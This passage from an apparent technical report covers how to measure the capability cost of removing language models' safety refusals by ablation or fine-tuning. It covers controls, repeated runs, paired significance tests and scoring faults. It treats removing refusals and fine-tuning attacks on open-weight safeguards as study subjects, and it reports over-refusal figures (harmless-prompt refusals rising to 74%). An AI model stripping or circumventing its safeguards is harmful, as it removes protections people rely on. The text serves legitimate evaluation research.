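However, keeping only the problems that the model solved introduces a bias of its own. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving the harmless version of each problem. The problems it solves have a baseline of 100%, but if it attempted them again it would solve only 80%. If it also solves 80% of the harmful versions, the study will show a loss of 20 points where there is none. Asking the harmless versions again and using the new score as the baseline removes the bias.

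The pairs would work for refusal ablation and compliance tuning as well. The altered model would answer the harmful versions, and the original model's score on the harmless twins would stand in for its missing score on the harmful ones. This would measure reasoning about a forbidden subject but not knowledge of it, since a sum about bombs requires no knowledge of explosives.

### Whether a taught refusal resembles a real one

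A released model learns to refuse over several stages of training, while it is also learning other things. The models in the taught-refusal design learned to refuse in a single training run, which made one to three passes over data where every answer was a refusal. Refusals learned this way may be easier to remove.

One reason to think so comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a study of 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material such as false facts about baking. Their activations differed from the original models' in a way that revealed the subject of the training, even on the first few words of unrelated web text. Cancelling this constant shift made the models worse on their training material and better on unrelated text. None of the 33 had learned to refuse a subject, but a refusal taught in one training run might depend on a similar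 shift, in which case it could be removed with unusually little loss of ability. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly eliminated the shift, although it sometimes weakened what the model was meant to learn. Adding unrelated text would probably also make taught refusals more realistic.

Refusing all mathematics is also a simpler task than refusing harmful questions. The model only has to detect that a question is mathematical, whereas a released model has to distinguish a harmful chemistry question from a harmless one, and may use some of its general reasoning to do so. Removing the released model's refusals could therefore do more damage.

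Teaching a model to refuse some prompts can also make it refuse others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse harmful political prompts lowered its rate of unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts in a test of over-caution from 2% to 74%. The steady scores on other subjects suggest that refusals did not spread in this way in Nikolić and colleagues' models. Anyone repeating the design should count refusals on those subjects, because a few refusals could look like a loss of ability caused by the teaching.

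The order of training can also matter. Son and colleagues trained models to refuse both unsafe questions and questions beyond their knowledge. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability, while the reverse order preserved it. A single run on a single kind of refusal can't reproduce such interactions. The small loss after counter-tuning therefore shows that a refusal can be removed with little loss of ability, but it is weak evidence that the same is true of a released model's refusals.

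### When multiple-choice scores can supply the baseline

The baseline for a released model's own refusals may be simpler to get. As described earlier, models almost always pick a letter on WMDP, even for questions they refuse to answer in writing. In November 2026, Epifantsev and colleagues traced this to the instruction to reply with a single letter.

They took 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused in most written trials but answered correctly as multiple choice, and varied the instructions while keeping the answer options. When the prompt didn't tell the model to reply with only a letter, the probability that the reply would begin with the model's usual opening word for a refusal was about 0.5. Adding that instruction lowered this probability to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Introducing the question as multiple choice, without the letter-only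 instruction, left the refusal probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Qwen3-8B behaved the same way, though the evidence is limited to these two small models and one benchmark.

Taught refusals differ here too. Nikolić and colleagues trained the same Llama model to refuse WMDP questions in multiple-choice form, so a taught refusal can block the answer letter as well.

If the original picks a letter on nearly every question, its multiple-choice score shows whether it can recognise the right answers, including those it would refuse to write out. The original, the altered model and the control can then all be scored on the same full set of questions. Epifantsev and colleagues also found that the models chose the correct letter about as often on questions they usually refused as on questions they never refused. So ρ in the formula above is probably close to zero for safety refusals on WMDP, and leaving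 out the refused questions would not distort the score much.

Multiple choice is less useful for estimating how well the original model would have answered in writing. Jin and colleagues treat multiple-choice scores as an upper bound on what a model can recall without options. In Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), models scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU questions with options than on the same questions without them, but there was no clear difference on a test of facts about AI.

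An experimenter could try to correct for the difference in format. Suppose the original model scores 70% with answer options on the questions it refuses to answer in writing, and that options raise its score on other questions by nine points. Its written score on the refused questions would then be about 61%. If the altered model scores 57% in writing, the loss is four points. But if the options don't help on the refused questions, the original's written score would have been 70% and the loss is 13 points. The correction is only useful if the experimenter can show that options help about equally on both sets of questions, for instance by comparing the two formats in the altered model, which answers both sets in either format.

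A letter-only test also doesn't let the model write out its working. Removing refusals could damage a model's ability to carry out a long calculation or plan an experiment while leaving its knowledge intact, and the test would not detect that damage.

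## Matching the amount of refusal removed, the settings and the repeats

Each score for an altered model or a control comes from one version of it, with a particular number of training steps, edit strength and random seed. Another version would score differently, and the difference can easily be larger than the capability lost by removing refusals. It is therefore safer to compare the models at several strengths and to repeat the runs.

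### Capability against refusal removed

Suppose an experimenter saves a compliance-tuned model and its control at several points during training and tests every copy. The numbers below are invented, and the last row is the example from earlier sections.

| Training steps | Harmful requests the tuned model refuses | Tuned model's score | Control's score | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80 | 80 | 0 |
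| 50 | 40% | 79 | 79.5 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 8% | 78 | 79 | −1 |
| 200 | 3% | 76.5 | 78 | −1.5 |
| 400 | 2% | 74 | 76 | −2 |

After 100 steps, most of the refusals have gone and the total change is −2. Testing only after 400 steps would give a total change of −6 and a removal-specific change twice as large as at 100 steps, even though the refusal rate falls by only six percentage points in between. Losing those six points is unlikely to reduce capability as much as losing the first 82, so the removal-specific change probably grows for another reason, such as a mismatch between the two datasets.

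If a plot of A − C against the amount of refusal removed falls steadily, the loss probably comes from removing refusals. If most of the fall comes after the refusals have gone, overtraining is a more likely cause. Refusal ablation has no training steps, so the experimenter can instead vary the fraction of the component along r that the edit removes, and make a control edit for each strength.

The published data are much less tidy. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young applied several kinds of ablation to ten open models. For each combination, an automatic search tried about 100 settings and kept the one that left the fewest refusals while holding KL divergence to 0.1 or less. These are the results of four kinds of edit to Gemma-4-31B, which originally refused 89.3% of harmful requests:

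| Edit | Harmful requests still refused | Average change on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.1% | −1.2 |
| B | 67.8% | −2.8 |
| C | 40.4% | −0.5 |
| D | 0.6% | −2.2 |

The edits come from different methods, so they don't form a single curve, but they show how misleading one point can be. Edit B removed about a quarter as much refusal as edit D and did slightly more damage. Edit A failed to remove any refusals, so it can serve as an unintended control. Relative to edit A, the change specific to removing refusals is −1.0 for edit D and +0.7 for edit C. This control is rough because the four methods change the weights in different ways, and differences this small could be chance.

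Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, applied the same idea to fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models. Most studies test a model only before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed point out that a model whose safeguards hold for 400 training steps resists much better than one whose safeguards fail at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested each one every 100 steps. They then multiplied a safety score by a capability score at each test and calculated the area under the resulting curve:

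TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt,

where TRI stands for "tamper resistance integral" and t is the training step. They found that models did not always degrade steadily, and sometimes recovered for a while. Some of that may be noise, since each benchmark had only 100 questions.

The schedule of repeated tests is more useful than the TRI for measuring how much capability is lost when refusals are removed. The TRI multiplies a safety score by a capability score, so a model with 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for capability gets the same result as one with the scores reversed. The safety score is the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can look safer by becoming less capable. One model with built-in defences averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. Both figures imply accuracy below chance, so the model probably often failed to choose an option. An experimenter studying refusals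 should replace this safety score with a refusal rate, and plot refusal rate and capability separately.

### What to hold equal

An experimenter comparing two methods of removing refusals should match them on residual refusal, as with the raw and cleaned edits described earlier. An altered model can't be matched to its control this way, because the control still refuses. Residual refusal is also uninformative near zero. In the invented example, the tuned model refuses 3% of requests after 200 steps and 2% after 400, but its scores at those two points differ by 2.5 points.

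A control run should have the same number of training steps and the same learning rate (the size of each step) as the compliance run, but the two runs may still disturb the model by different amounts. A model that already answers the control prompts well has little to learn from them, so its updates tend to cancel out, while the compliance data keeps pushing the weights in one direction.

The experimenter could instead match the distance that the weights have moved. But a small distance doesn't guarantee small side effects, because training on one example spills over to others through the inner product of their gradients, as in SAVeR²'s formula for a single training step. Let g be the gradient that makes a training answer more probable, and q the one that makes the right answer to a test question more probable. A training step of size η moves the weights by ηg, and changes the log-probability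 of the right answer by approximately

η(g·q).

Suppose a model has only two weights and η is 0.01. The compliance example has gradient (3, 4), the control example has gradient (4, −3) and an algebra question has gradient (−4, −3). Both training steps move the weights by 0.05. The compliance step changes the log-probability of the right algebra answer by 0.01 × (−12 − 12) = −0.24, and the control step changes it by 0.01 × (−16 + 9) = −0.07. Although the steps are the same size, the compliance step does more than three times the damage because its gradient points more directly against the algebra question's gradient.

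The damage from such a step is at most the distance times the length of q. That limit can be high even when the weights barely move, so a small distance is not evidence that either model is unharmed.

KL divergence is a more relevant measure, but its value depends on the prompts and on how much of each answer the experimenter includes. Young's limit of 0.1 applied only to the first token of each reply to 100 harmless prompts. An edit can barely change the start of an answer but disrupt the reasoning that follows, and first-token KL did not predict capability loss in Young's models.

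For compliance tuning, the most defensible main comparison is between an altered model and a control trained with the same settings and number of steps, with weight distance and KL reported for both. If the control has changed much less than the altered model, the experimenter can train a second control for longer, until its KL matches the altered model's, and report both estimates.

### How settings and searching change the cost

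In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues criticise how researchers choose these settings. Two widely cited papers propose methods of fine-tuning a model without weakening its safety. Their results are hard to compare because they used different layers, learning rates and numbers of passes over the data, and tested the results with different harmful questions and judges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should set a definite capability goal for fine-tuning and choose the settings that best meet it, as people who fine-tune models for practical use do.

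In one study, researchers trained four small models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings and five passes over the data. Accuracy on the training task usually rose throughout. The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell, and for both 8-billion-parameter models it ended close to where it had started. Had the researchers stopped after one pass, they would have concluded that fine-tuning weakened these two models' safety, although little of that change remained after five.

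Choosing a different saved version can also create a large cost. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes from LoRA training to protect safety, on Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K:

| Version of the trained model | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate version | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
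| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |

One version of SafeLoRA scores 0.7 points below ordinary LoRA on capability and the other scores 18.7 points below, although the two differ by only 0.7 points in harmful answers. Someone who compared only the safer version with ordinary LoRA would conclude that protecting safety greatly reduces capability.

Applying this argument to refusal removal requires one goal for the compliance run and another for the control. For the compliance run, the experimenter can limit residual refusal to, say, 5% and choose the setting with the best capability score within that limit. Setting a goal for the control is harder, because it has no refusals to remove. Choosing the control with the highest capability score could select the gentlest training, which hardly changes the model, and the generic change would then be close to zero. The control needs a learning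 goal instead, such as a given improvement on examples held back from its training data. Reusing the compliance run's settings for the control is simpler, but it favours the compliance-tuned model, because those settings suited its data and may not suit the control's.

The experimenter should also put the same effort into searching for each model's settings, because the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate a model's ability. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and noise gives each measured score a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 points too high. If the experimenter searched only for the compliance-tuned model's settings, this bias would hide a real loss of almost two points. Testing the chosen model on fresh questions removes the bias.

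A search can also exaggerate the capability lost by removing refusals if it stops too early or limits KL too tightly. On Qwen3.8-27B, Young recorded how many of 100 harmful prompts the best edited model still refused under different KL limits. With one method, it refused 98 at a limit of 0.05, 63 at 0.1 and 21 at 0.2. With another, it refused 53, 47 and 37. The two methods change places between 0.1 and 0.2, so a comparison at any single limit would be arbitrary. Eight of Young's 42 main searches were also still improving after 75 trials. For some of the same original models, other people had already published edited versions that refused far fewer requests than Young's best, with average benchmark losses of less than a point. A seemingly unavoidable tradeoff between removing refusals and preserving capability may therefore be a limit of the search.

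### Checking how much refusal has gone

Refusal is harder to measure accurately after an edit than before it. The method that needs the least computation is to search each answer for words and phrases typical of refusals. Young compared a list of 33 of these with WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals and harmful answers. The two methods agreed on about 92% of answers from the original models, but on only 72% of answers from the edited models in the main study. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, fell from 0.73 to 0.40. On edited models, WildGuard agreed much better with a second judge model, with a kappa of 0.82.

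Much of the disagreement seems to come from warnings. An edited model may answer a harmful request in full and then add that the activity is illegal, which the keyword search counts as a refusal. Of the answers that only the keyword search counted as refusals, about 91% matched words such as "illegal" or "harmful" but contained none of the listed phrases for declining a request. For edit D of Gemma-4-31B, the keyword search counted 22.3% of answers as refusals and WildGuard counted 0.6%.

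Reading only the first 100 tokens of each answer excludes most late warnings. With that change, the keyword search and WildGuard gave nearly the same average refusal rate across the edited models, but they still differed by an average of seven points on individual models. Two models matched on keyword counts could therefore have had quite different amounts of refusal removed.

Nobody checked these answers by hand, so WildGuard may also be wrong about some of them. For each pair of models, Young recommends having people label about 100 answers on which the methods disagree and a smaller sample on which they agree. If the error rate among the disagreements is about 10%, a sample of 100 would estimate it to within roughly six percentage points. The second sample is necessary because methods that agree can still make the same mistake.

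Automatic judges are particularly unreliable when fine-tuning has damaged a model's ability to write. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers. The model's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, but it also began answering unrelated prompts, including harmful requests, with single letters. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. This inflated the measured share of harmful answers, which rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

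The same fault could make a broken control appear to have lost its refusals, or make a useless altered model appear fully compliant. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which shows how improbable the text is under another language model. Measuring compliance separately from refusal also helps. In Young's main study, a separate classifier labelled only about 75% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful answers. The rest may include harmless partial answers, evasions and answers too poor to be useful.

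The test prompts matter as much as the judge. Averaged over three kinds of edit, the newer of Young's two Gemma models refused 49.3 percentage points more of the malicious-code requests than the older one, but 6.8 points fewer of the requests from four public test sets. Refusal rates also differ between the original models, from 56% to 90% in Young's main study. The share of originally refused prompts that the altered model still refuses is therefore more useful for comparing models than the raw refusal rate.

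Finally, the experimenter should run these checks on the finished model. When Young saved five edited copies of Gemma-2-27B, the software dropped a setting that affects how the model processes text. The reloaded copies had a KL divergence of 0.40 to 0.49 without the setting and 0.07 to 0.11 once it was restored, though their weights were identical both times. One copy refused 52 of 100 prompts without the setting and 74 with it.

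### How many runs and how many questions

Even with perfect judges, one run is not enough to show how much refusal a method removes. Young repeated ten edits with a second random seed, using five methods on each of two small Qwen models. The refusal rate changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and at most 25.2. With one method, the newer model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one on the first seed, but there was no difference on the second.

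If d is the difference between the two seeds for each edit, the standard deviation of a single run is

σ = √(Σd² ÷ 2n),

where n is the number of edits repeated. For Young's ten edits this gives 9.2 pp. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 12.9 pp. Two single runs can therefore differ by about 26 pp, or two standard deviations, by chance.

That threshold is only approximate. Ten pairs leave a wide range for σ, from 6.4 to 16.1 pp. Three of the repeats also used a different batch size, and without them the threshold falls to about 20 pp. The variation probably also shrinks as the refusal rate nears 0% or 100%. Young's alternative calculation, which allows for this, gives a standard deviation of about half a point for a model that refuses 0.6% of requests and about 21 points for one that refuses half. Repeats therefore matter most when an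 edit has removed only some of the refusals.

Young's benchmark tables cover only the first seed, so they don't show how much capability scores vary between runs, but they do suggest a rough upper limit. For the two small Qwen models, the average benchmark changes from the five edits had standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.7 points. On MMLU-Pro alone, the figures were about 1.2 and 0.7. These spreads also include differences between methods and noise from the questions, so run-to-run variation is probably no larger than about a point. Capability scores after ablation therefore seem much steadier than refusal rates. They may be less steady after compliance tuning, as the inconsistent results from the rewording experiments suggest.

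An experimenter with a fixed budget has to divide it between more runs and more questions. Suppose there are n runs each of the altered model and the control, and each pair of runs answers m fresh questions. Let s be the run-to-run standard deviation in capability, and d now be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. When the difference between the models is small, the variance of the estimate of A − C is approximately

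(2s² + d/m) ÷ n.

More runs reduce both parts of the variance, while more questions reduce only the second. But each run has a fixed cost. In Young's study, a search for one of the simpler edits took a median of 18 minutes, and evaluating a model on about 4,000 prompts took a little over 20. A new run therefore costs roughly as much as answering 3,000 questions. If s is one point, d is 10% and the budget for each kind of model is equivalent to 16,000 answers, the options include:

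| Runs of each model | Questions per run | Margin of error on A − C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,000 | ±2.9 points |
| 2 | 5,000 | ±2.1 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | ±1.7 points |
| 5 | 200 | ±2.4 points |

With one run of each model, even an unlimited number of questions would leave a margin of 2.8 points. Four runs with 1,000 questions each do much better for the same money. In general, if a run costs as much as answering T questions, the best number of questions per run is

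m = √(dT ÷ 2s²),

which here is √(0.1 × 3,000 ÷ 0.0002), or about 1,200. A compliance run that cost as much as 50,000 answers would raise this to 5,000. If s were only 0.3 points, the best number for the cheaper runs would be about 4,000. Using the same questions for every run also favours more questions, because some of the question noise then no longer averages out.

This calculation holds only if the runs are independent. Young used the same seed for every run in the main study, so searches over the same range of settings began with the same 30 random trials, and two pairs of models ended up with identical settings. Using a different seed for every run avoids this. Ablation without a random search has no seed to change, but the experimenter can draw a new sample of prompts and recompute the direction each time.

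## Separating real changes from noise, scoring faults and contamination

Repeating an alteration shows how much a score varies from one run to the next. Scores also depend on which questions a benchmark contains, how a program scores the answers, and whether the questions were in the model's training data. Most changes after refusal removal are a point or two, and any of these factors can produce a change of that size.

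### Comparing two models question by question

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that could test the same skill, and another sample would give a different score. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the sampling error) is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For a model with 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.45 points. If two such models answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be √2 times as large, or about 2.0 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so only a difference of more than four points would be distinguishable from chance.

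An altered model and its control normally answer the same questions, and they mostly find the same ones difficult. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends subtracting the scores question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Only the flips matter, meaning the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If d is the share of questions that flip and the models are about equally accurate, the standard error is

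√(d ÷ n).

With 100 flips in 1,000 questions, the standard error of the paired difference is 1.0 point, half the unpaired figure. Matching that precision without pairing would take more than 4,000 questions per model.

Pairing needs each model's result on every question, which few studies publish. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original, and none came with question-by-question results for the tests it relied on. A reader who has only total scores must use the wider margin or guess at d.

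Both formulas also assume that the questions are independent. A multilingual test may contain the same problem in ten languages, and a model that can't solve it in one language will often fail in the others. When Miller accounted for related questions, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on one such test and tripled on a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

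A model can also answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this noise is typically larger than the noise from sampling questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, using ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. These figures should be smaller for refusal removal, because an altered model's answers match its original's more closely than the answers of the two models in that example match each other. Making the model's answers less random is a poor substitute for averaging, because it changes the behaviour under test and can shift the average score.

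Test results vary somewhat between runs even with the randomness turned off. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested an unaltered Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions, then repeated the test with the same command, on different hardware and with different software. The result changed on between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions because tiny rounding differences accumulate.

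The practitioner project Abliterlitics tests altered models that people can download. Its *Gemma 4 E4B* compares 23 altered versions of a small Google model, two of which turned out to have identical weights. Their scores still differed by 0.45 points on GSM8K and 1.0 point on GPQA Diamond. An experimenter can measure this noise floor by running the original model through the whole test twice.

### Testing whether the flips are lopsided

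Suppose an altered model and its control answer the same 1,000 questions, and on 100 of them only one model is right. The control is right on 60 of these and the altered model on 40, so the altered model scores two percentage points lower. If neither model were better, each of the 100 questions would be equally likely to favor either one. McNemar's test (1947) calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven.

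A hundred coin tosses give 60 or more heads 2.8% of the time, and at least 60 of either heads or tails 5.7% of the time. McNemar's own approximation uses the statistic

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c),

where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. Here it is 20² ÷ 100 = 4, which corresponds to a probability of 4.6%. The same result is therefore significant at the 5% level by two versions of the test and not by the third. An experimenter has to choose the version before seeing the data. Kübler and colleagues use the exact one-sided version, because they only want to know whether compression has made a model worse. Removing refusals can also raise a score, so the exact two-sided version is the safer choice here.

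The 900 questions on which the models agree don't affect the test. If the same 60 and 40 flips had come from 10,000 questions, the probability would be the same, although the scores would differ by only 0.2 points. Questions that never flip therefore cost money without adding evidence. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with a little randomness, and found that 5,604 never flipped. Dropping these nearly halved the benchmark and kept 86% of the flips caused by strong compression. The other 14% were on the dropped questions, so a shortened benchmark can miss some of the damage.

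Testing many benchmarks makes false alarms more likely. With eight independent benchmarks and no real change, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three. Holm's correction reduces this risk by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and applying a stricter threshold to the smaller ones. The smallest has to be below 0.05 ÷ 8, the next below 0.05 ÷ 7, and so on until one fails. With 100 flips on a 1,000-question benchmark, the smallest p-value would pass only if the flips split at least 65 to 35, a difference of three percentage points in score.

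Another option is to combine the benchmarks into a single test, which Kübler and colleagues do in three ways. The first pools all the flips, and works best when every benchmark has dropped a little. The second compares the most significant drop with the largest that chance would produce among that many benchmarks, and works best when only one has dropped. The third, Fisher's method, multiplies the benchmarks' separate p-values and lies between the other two. The choice of method can change the conclusion. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 8 bits, the first method gave a p-value of 21%, but the second gave 1.4%. Refusal ablation often lowers TruthfulQA scores much more than other benchmark scores, so a pooled test alone could miss its main effect.

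### Showing that a loss is small

Suppose the 100 flips had instead split 52 to 48. The altered model would score 0.4 points lower, a difference nowhere near significant. That result would not show that removing refusals left capability intact, because the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.6, so a real loss of two points is possible. With few enough questions, almost any loss will fail to reach significance.

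To show that a loss is small, an experimenter must choose an equivalence margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest difference they will treat as unimportant. For someone testing how dangerous a model could become, it might be the largest loss that would leave the safety assessment unchanged. The models count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.) In the 52-to-48 example, the interval runs from −2.04 to +1.24 points, so the result narrowly fails with a margin of two points and passes with a margin of three.

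A loss can also be real but too small to matter. Kübler and colleagues found that compressing part of the working memory of Llama-3.3-70B lowered its score by 0.29 points on about 20,000 questions. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.025, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 90% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, well within a one-point margin.

The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, when the models really are equally good, is about

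n = 8.6 × d ÷ m²,

where m is the margin. For example:

| Margin | 5% of questions flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 480 | 950 | 1,900 |
| ±2 points | 1,100 | 2,100 | 4,300 |
| ±1 point | 4,300 | 8,600 | 17,100 |

Singh publishes similar figures for compressed models but uses 6.2 instead of 8.6. With 6.2, two equally good models would pass only about 60% of the time, because the interval has to fit between both ends of the margin. The smaller number is right for an experimenter who only wants to rule out a loss. Both numbers give minimums, because a model with a small real loss is closer to the edge of the margin and needs more questions to pass.

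The number of questions required depends on what share of them flip, and that share has little to do with difficulty. In Singh's data, a typical compressed model flips 14% of MMLU questions but only 5% of GPQA questions, although GPQA is the harder test. GPQA Diamond is still too small for most purposes. With 198 questions and 5% flips, the 90% interval extends 2.6 points on either side of the estimate, so even identical scores would not establish equivalence within two points.

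None of the 16 claims that Singh audited had a margin set in advance. Claims that refusal removal leaves capability intact have the same weakness if they rest only on small or non-significant differences. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, for example, a single benchmark score has a standard error of 0.7 to 3.9 points, so the paper treats differences of one or two points as noise. That is a good reason not to read them as losses, but it doesn't show that no capability was lost.

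### Equal scores with different answers

Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel in the total score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, the 2024 study of compressed models that popularised the term "flips", reports that accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers changed. Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons from public records. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of questions that flipped was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

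However, the number of flips does not measure damage. The repeated tests of Llama-3.1-8B showed that some flips occur even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler and colleagues also compared two compressed versions of that model that flipped almost equal shares of questions, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first had lost no measurable accuracy and the second had lost 0.79 points. The two versions differ in the balance between the two directions of flips, so a study should report the number in each direction.

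In a study of refusal removal, the two numbers can also suggest that the control is too gentle. Suppose the control changes the original model's result on 90 questions and the altered model changes it on 190. The altered model was disrupted more, even if the two scores are close. Some of the questions that flip from wrong to right will be ones the original model refused. Counting those separately shows how much of a gain comes from answering more questions and how much from answering them better.

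Flips are also the best place to look for scoring faults. An experimenter who reads 50 answers that went from right to wrong will soon notice if many are empty, cut short, or correct but badly formatted.

### Answers that never finish

An alteration can leave a reasoning model going round in circles until it reaches the limit on answer length. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares 12 altered versions of a larger model with the original. These are the results of the original and two of the variants on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K:

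| Model | Correct, all questions | No answer | Correct, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% |
| Variant A | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% |
| Variant B | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% |

Variant A scores 15.1 points lower than the original on the full test, but only 0.7 points lower on the questions it answered. Abliterlitics concludes that the variant's mathematical ability is intact and the whole gap comes from endless loops. It recommends using the score on answered questions as the true measure of capability.

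Separating the two numbers is useful, but the conclusion is too strong. As with refusals, the answered questions may not be typical, because a model is probably more likely to leave hard problems unanswered than easy ones. If so, the 1,002 questions that variant A answered are easier than average, and the original would have scored more than 88.7% on them. In total, the original got 1,081 questions right and variant A got 882. If, for example, 952 of the original's correct answers were among the 1,002, the original scored 95% on those questions, and variant A's loss on them is seven points instead of 0.7. The published totals are compatible with anything from a 12-point loss to a 12-point gain.

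The other benchmarks give some reason to suspect a larger loss. Abliterlitics scored MMLU-Pro and GPQA from the probabilities of the answer letters, without written reasoning, so loops could not affect the results. Variant A lost 5.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 8.1 on GPQA. Variant B, whose answered-only score on GSM8K fell by 2.7 points, lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro. Mathematical ability may have declined less than other abilities, but we can't confirm this from the answered-only scores.

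As with refusals, the remedy is to compare the models only on questions that all of them finished, and to report the share that each left unfinished. An experimenter can also rerun the unfinished questions with double the length limit. If most of them then end in a correct answer, the model just needed more space. If they run on to the new limit, it was stuck. The score on all questions still matters to anyone who wants to use the model, because an unanswered question is a failure in practice.

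Loop counts also need to be compared with a control. Variant A came from a small edit to 12 weight matrices, and an edit of the same size unrelated to refusal might have caused as many loops. Abliterlitics did not test such an edit on this model, so the 16-point rise in unanswered questions may include damage that editing the weights would cause even without removing refusals.

A token limit can also cut off ordinary answers. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* limited GSM8K answers to 512 tokens, which is enough for a short calculation, but a model that has learned to give long explanations could lose marks by reaching the limit. Altered models sometimes write much more than the original. On 400 harmful requests in Abliterlitics' comparison of Gemma 4 E4B variants, the original's answers averaged 566 tokens and none reached the limit of 8,096. The answers of one fine-tuned variant, Deckard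 Expresso, averaged 2,924 tokens, and 90 of them reached the limit. Much of that difference arises because refusals are short, so we can't assume the same difference for mathematics. Most software records whether each answer ended naturally or hit the limit, and a study should report the share that hit it for every model.

### Formats, templates and failed requests

GSM8K normally requires the final answer to follow a particular marker. Strict scoring looks for that marker, while flexible scoring takes the last number in the answer. The original Gemma 4 E4B scored 87.0% under strict scoring and 88.0% under flexible scoring. The variant Deckard Expresso scored 60.4% and 81.0%, losses of 26.5 and 7.0 points, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent damage to its mathematics was a change in how it presented the answer. A different variant, fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, lost 17.1 points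 under strict scoring and 14.6 under flexible scoring, so most of its loss seems to be real.

The choice of marking method can matter even more than this. Singh marked one fixed set of GSM8K answers in two ways and got accuracies of 23.2% and 56.6%. Flexible marking can also be wrong. If a model ends with a remark such as "this took 3 steps", the 3 is marked instead of the answer. Reporting both scores and checking by hand some of the answers where the two methods disagree is more reliable than choosing one.

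Errors can also come from the chat template, the fixed pattern of markers that a program puts around each message to identify the speaker. When Abliterlitics first tested Gemma 4 E4B, the template opened a reasoning section and never closed it. The software therefore measured the probabilities of the answer letters at a point where the model would normally be generating reasoning, which lowered every multiple-choice score by about 25 points. A suspiciously low result revealed the problem.

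A fault that affects every model equally may still hide a difference by pushing all the scores towards the level of guessing. If it affects only one model, it looks like damage or improvement. Altered models often come with their own settings files, which may differ from the original's. Six of the 12 Gemma 4 12B variants had broken configuration files, which Abliterlitics replaced with the original's before testing. Using one template and one set of settings for every model avoids this problem, as long as the experimenter reads a few complete prompts to check that they are consistent.

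A test's standard setup may also not suit the model. Abliterlitics first ran GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt and a rule that stopped generation whenever the model wrote "Question:". The examples made the reasoning model reformat in loops, and the stop rule cut off its thinking, so 92% of the answers were empty. Removing the examples and the stop rule solved the problem.

Some empty answers are caused by failed requests rather than by the model. In one test of the original Gemma 4 E4B, 108 of 400 requests failed without an error message. If nobody had noticed, the program could have counted these as refusals or wrong answers. Either mistake would have been particularly harmful because it would have distorted every comparison with the original.

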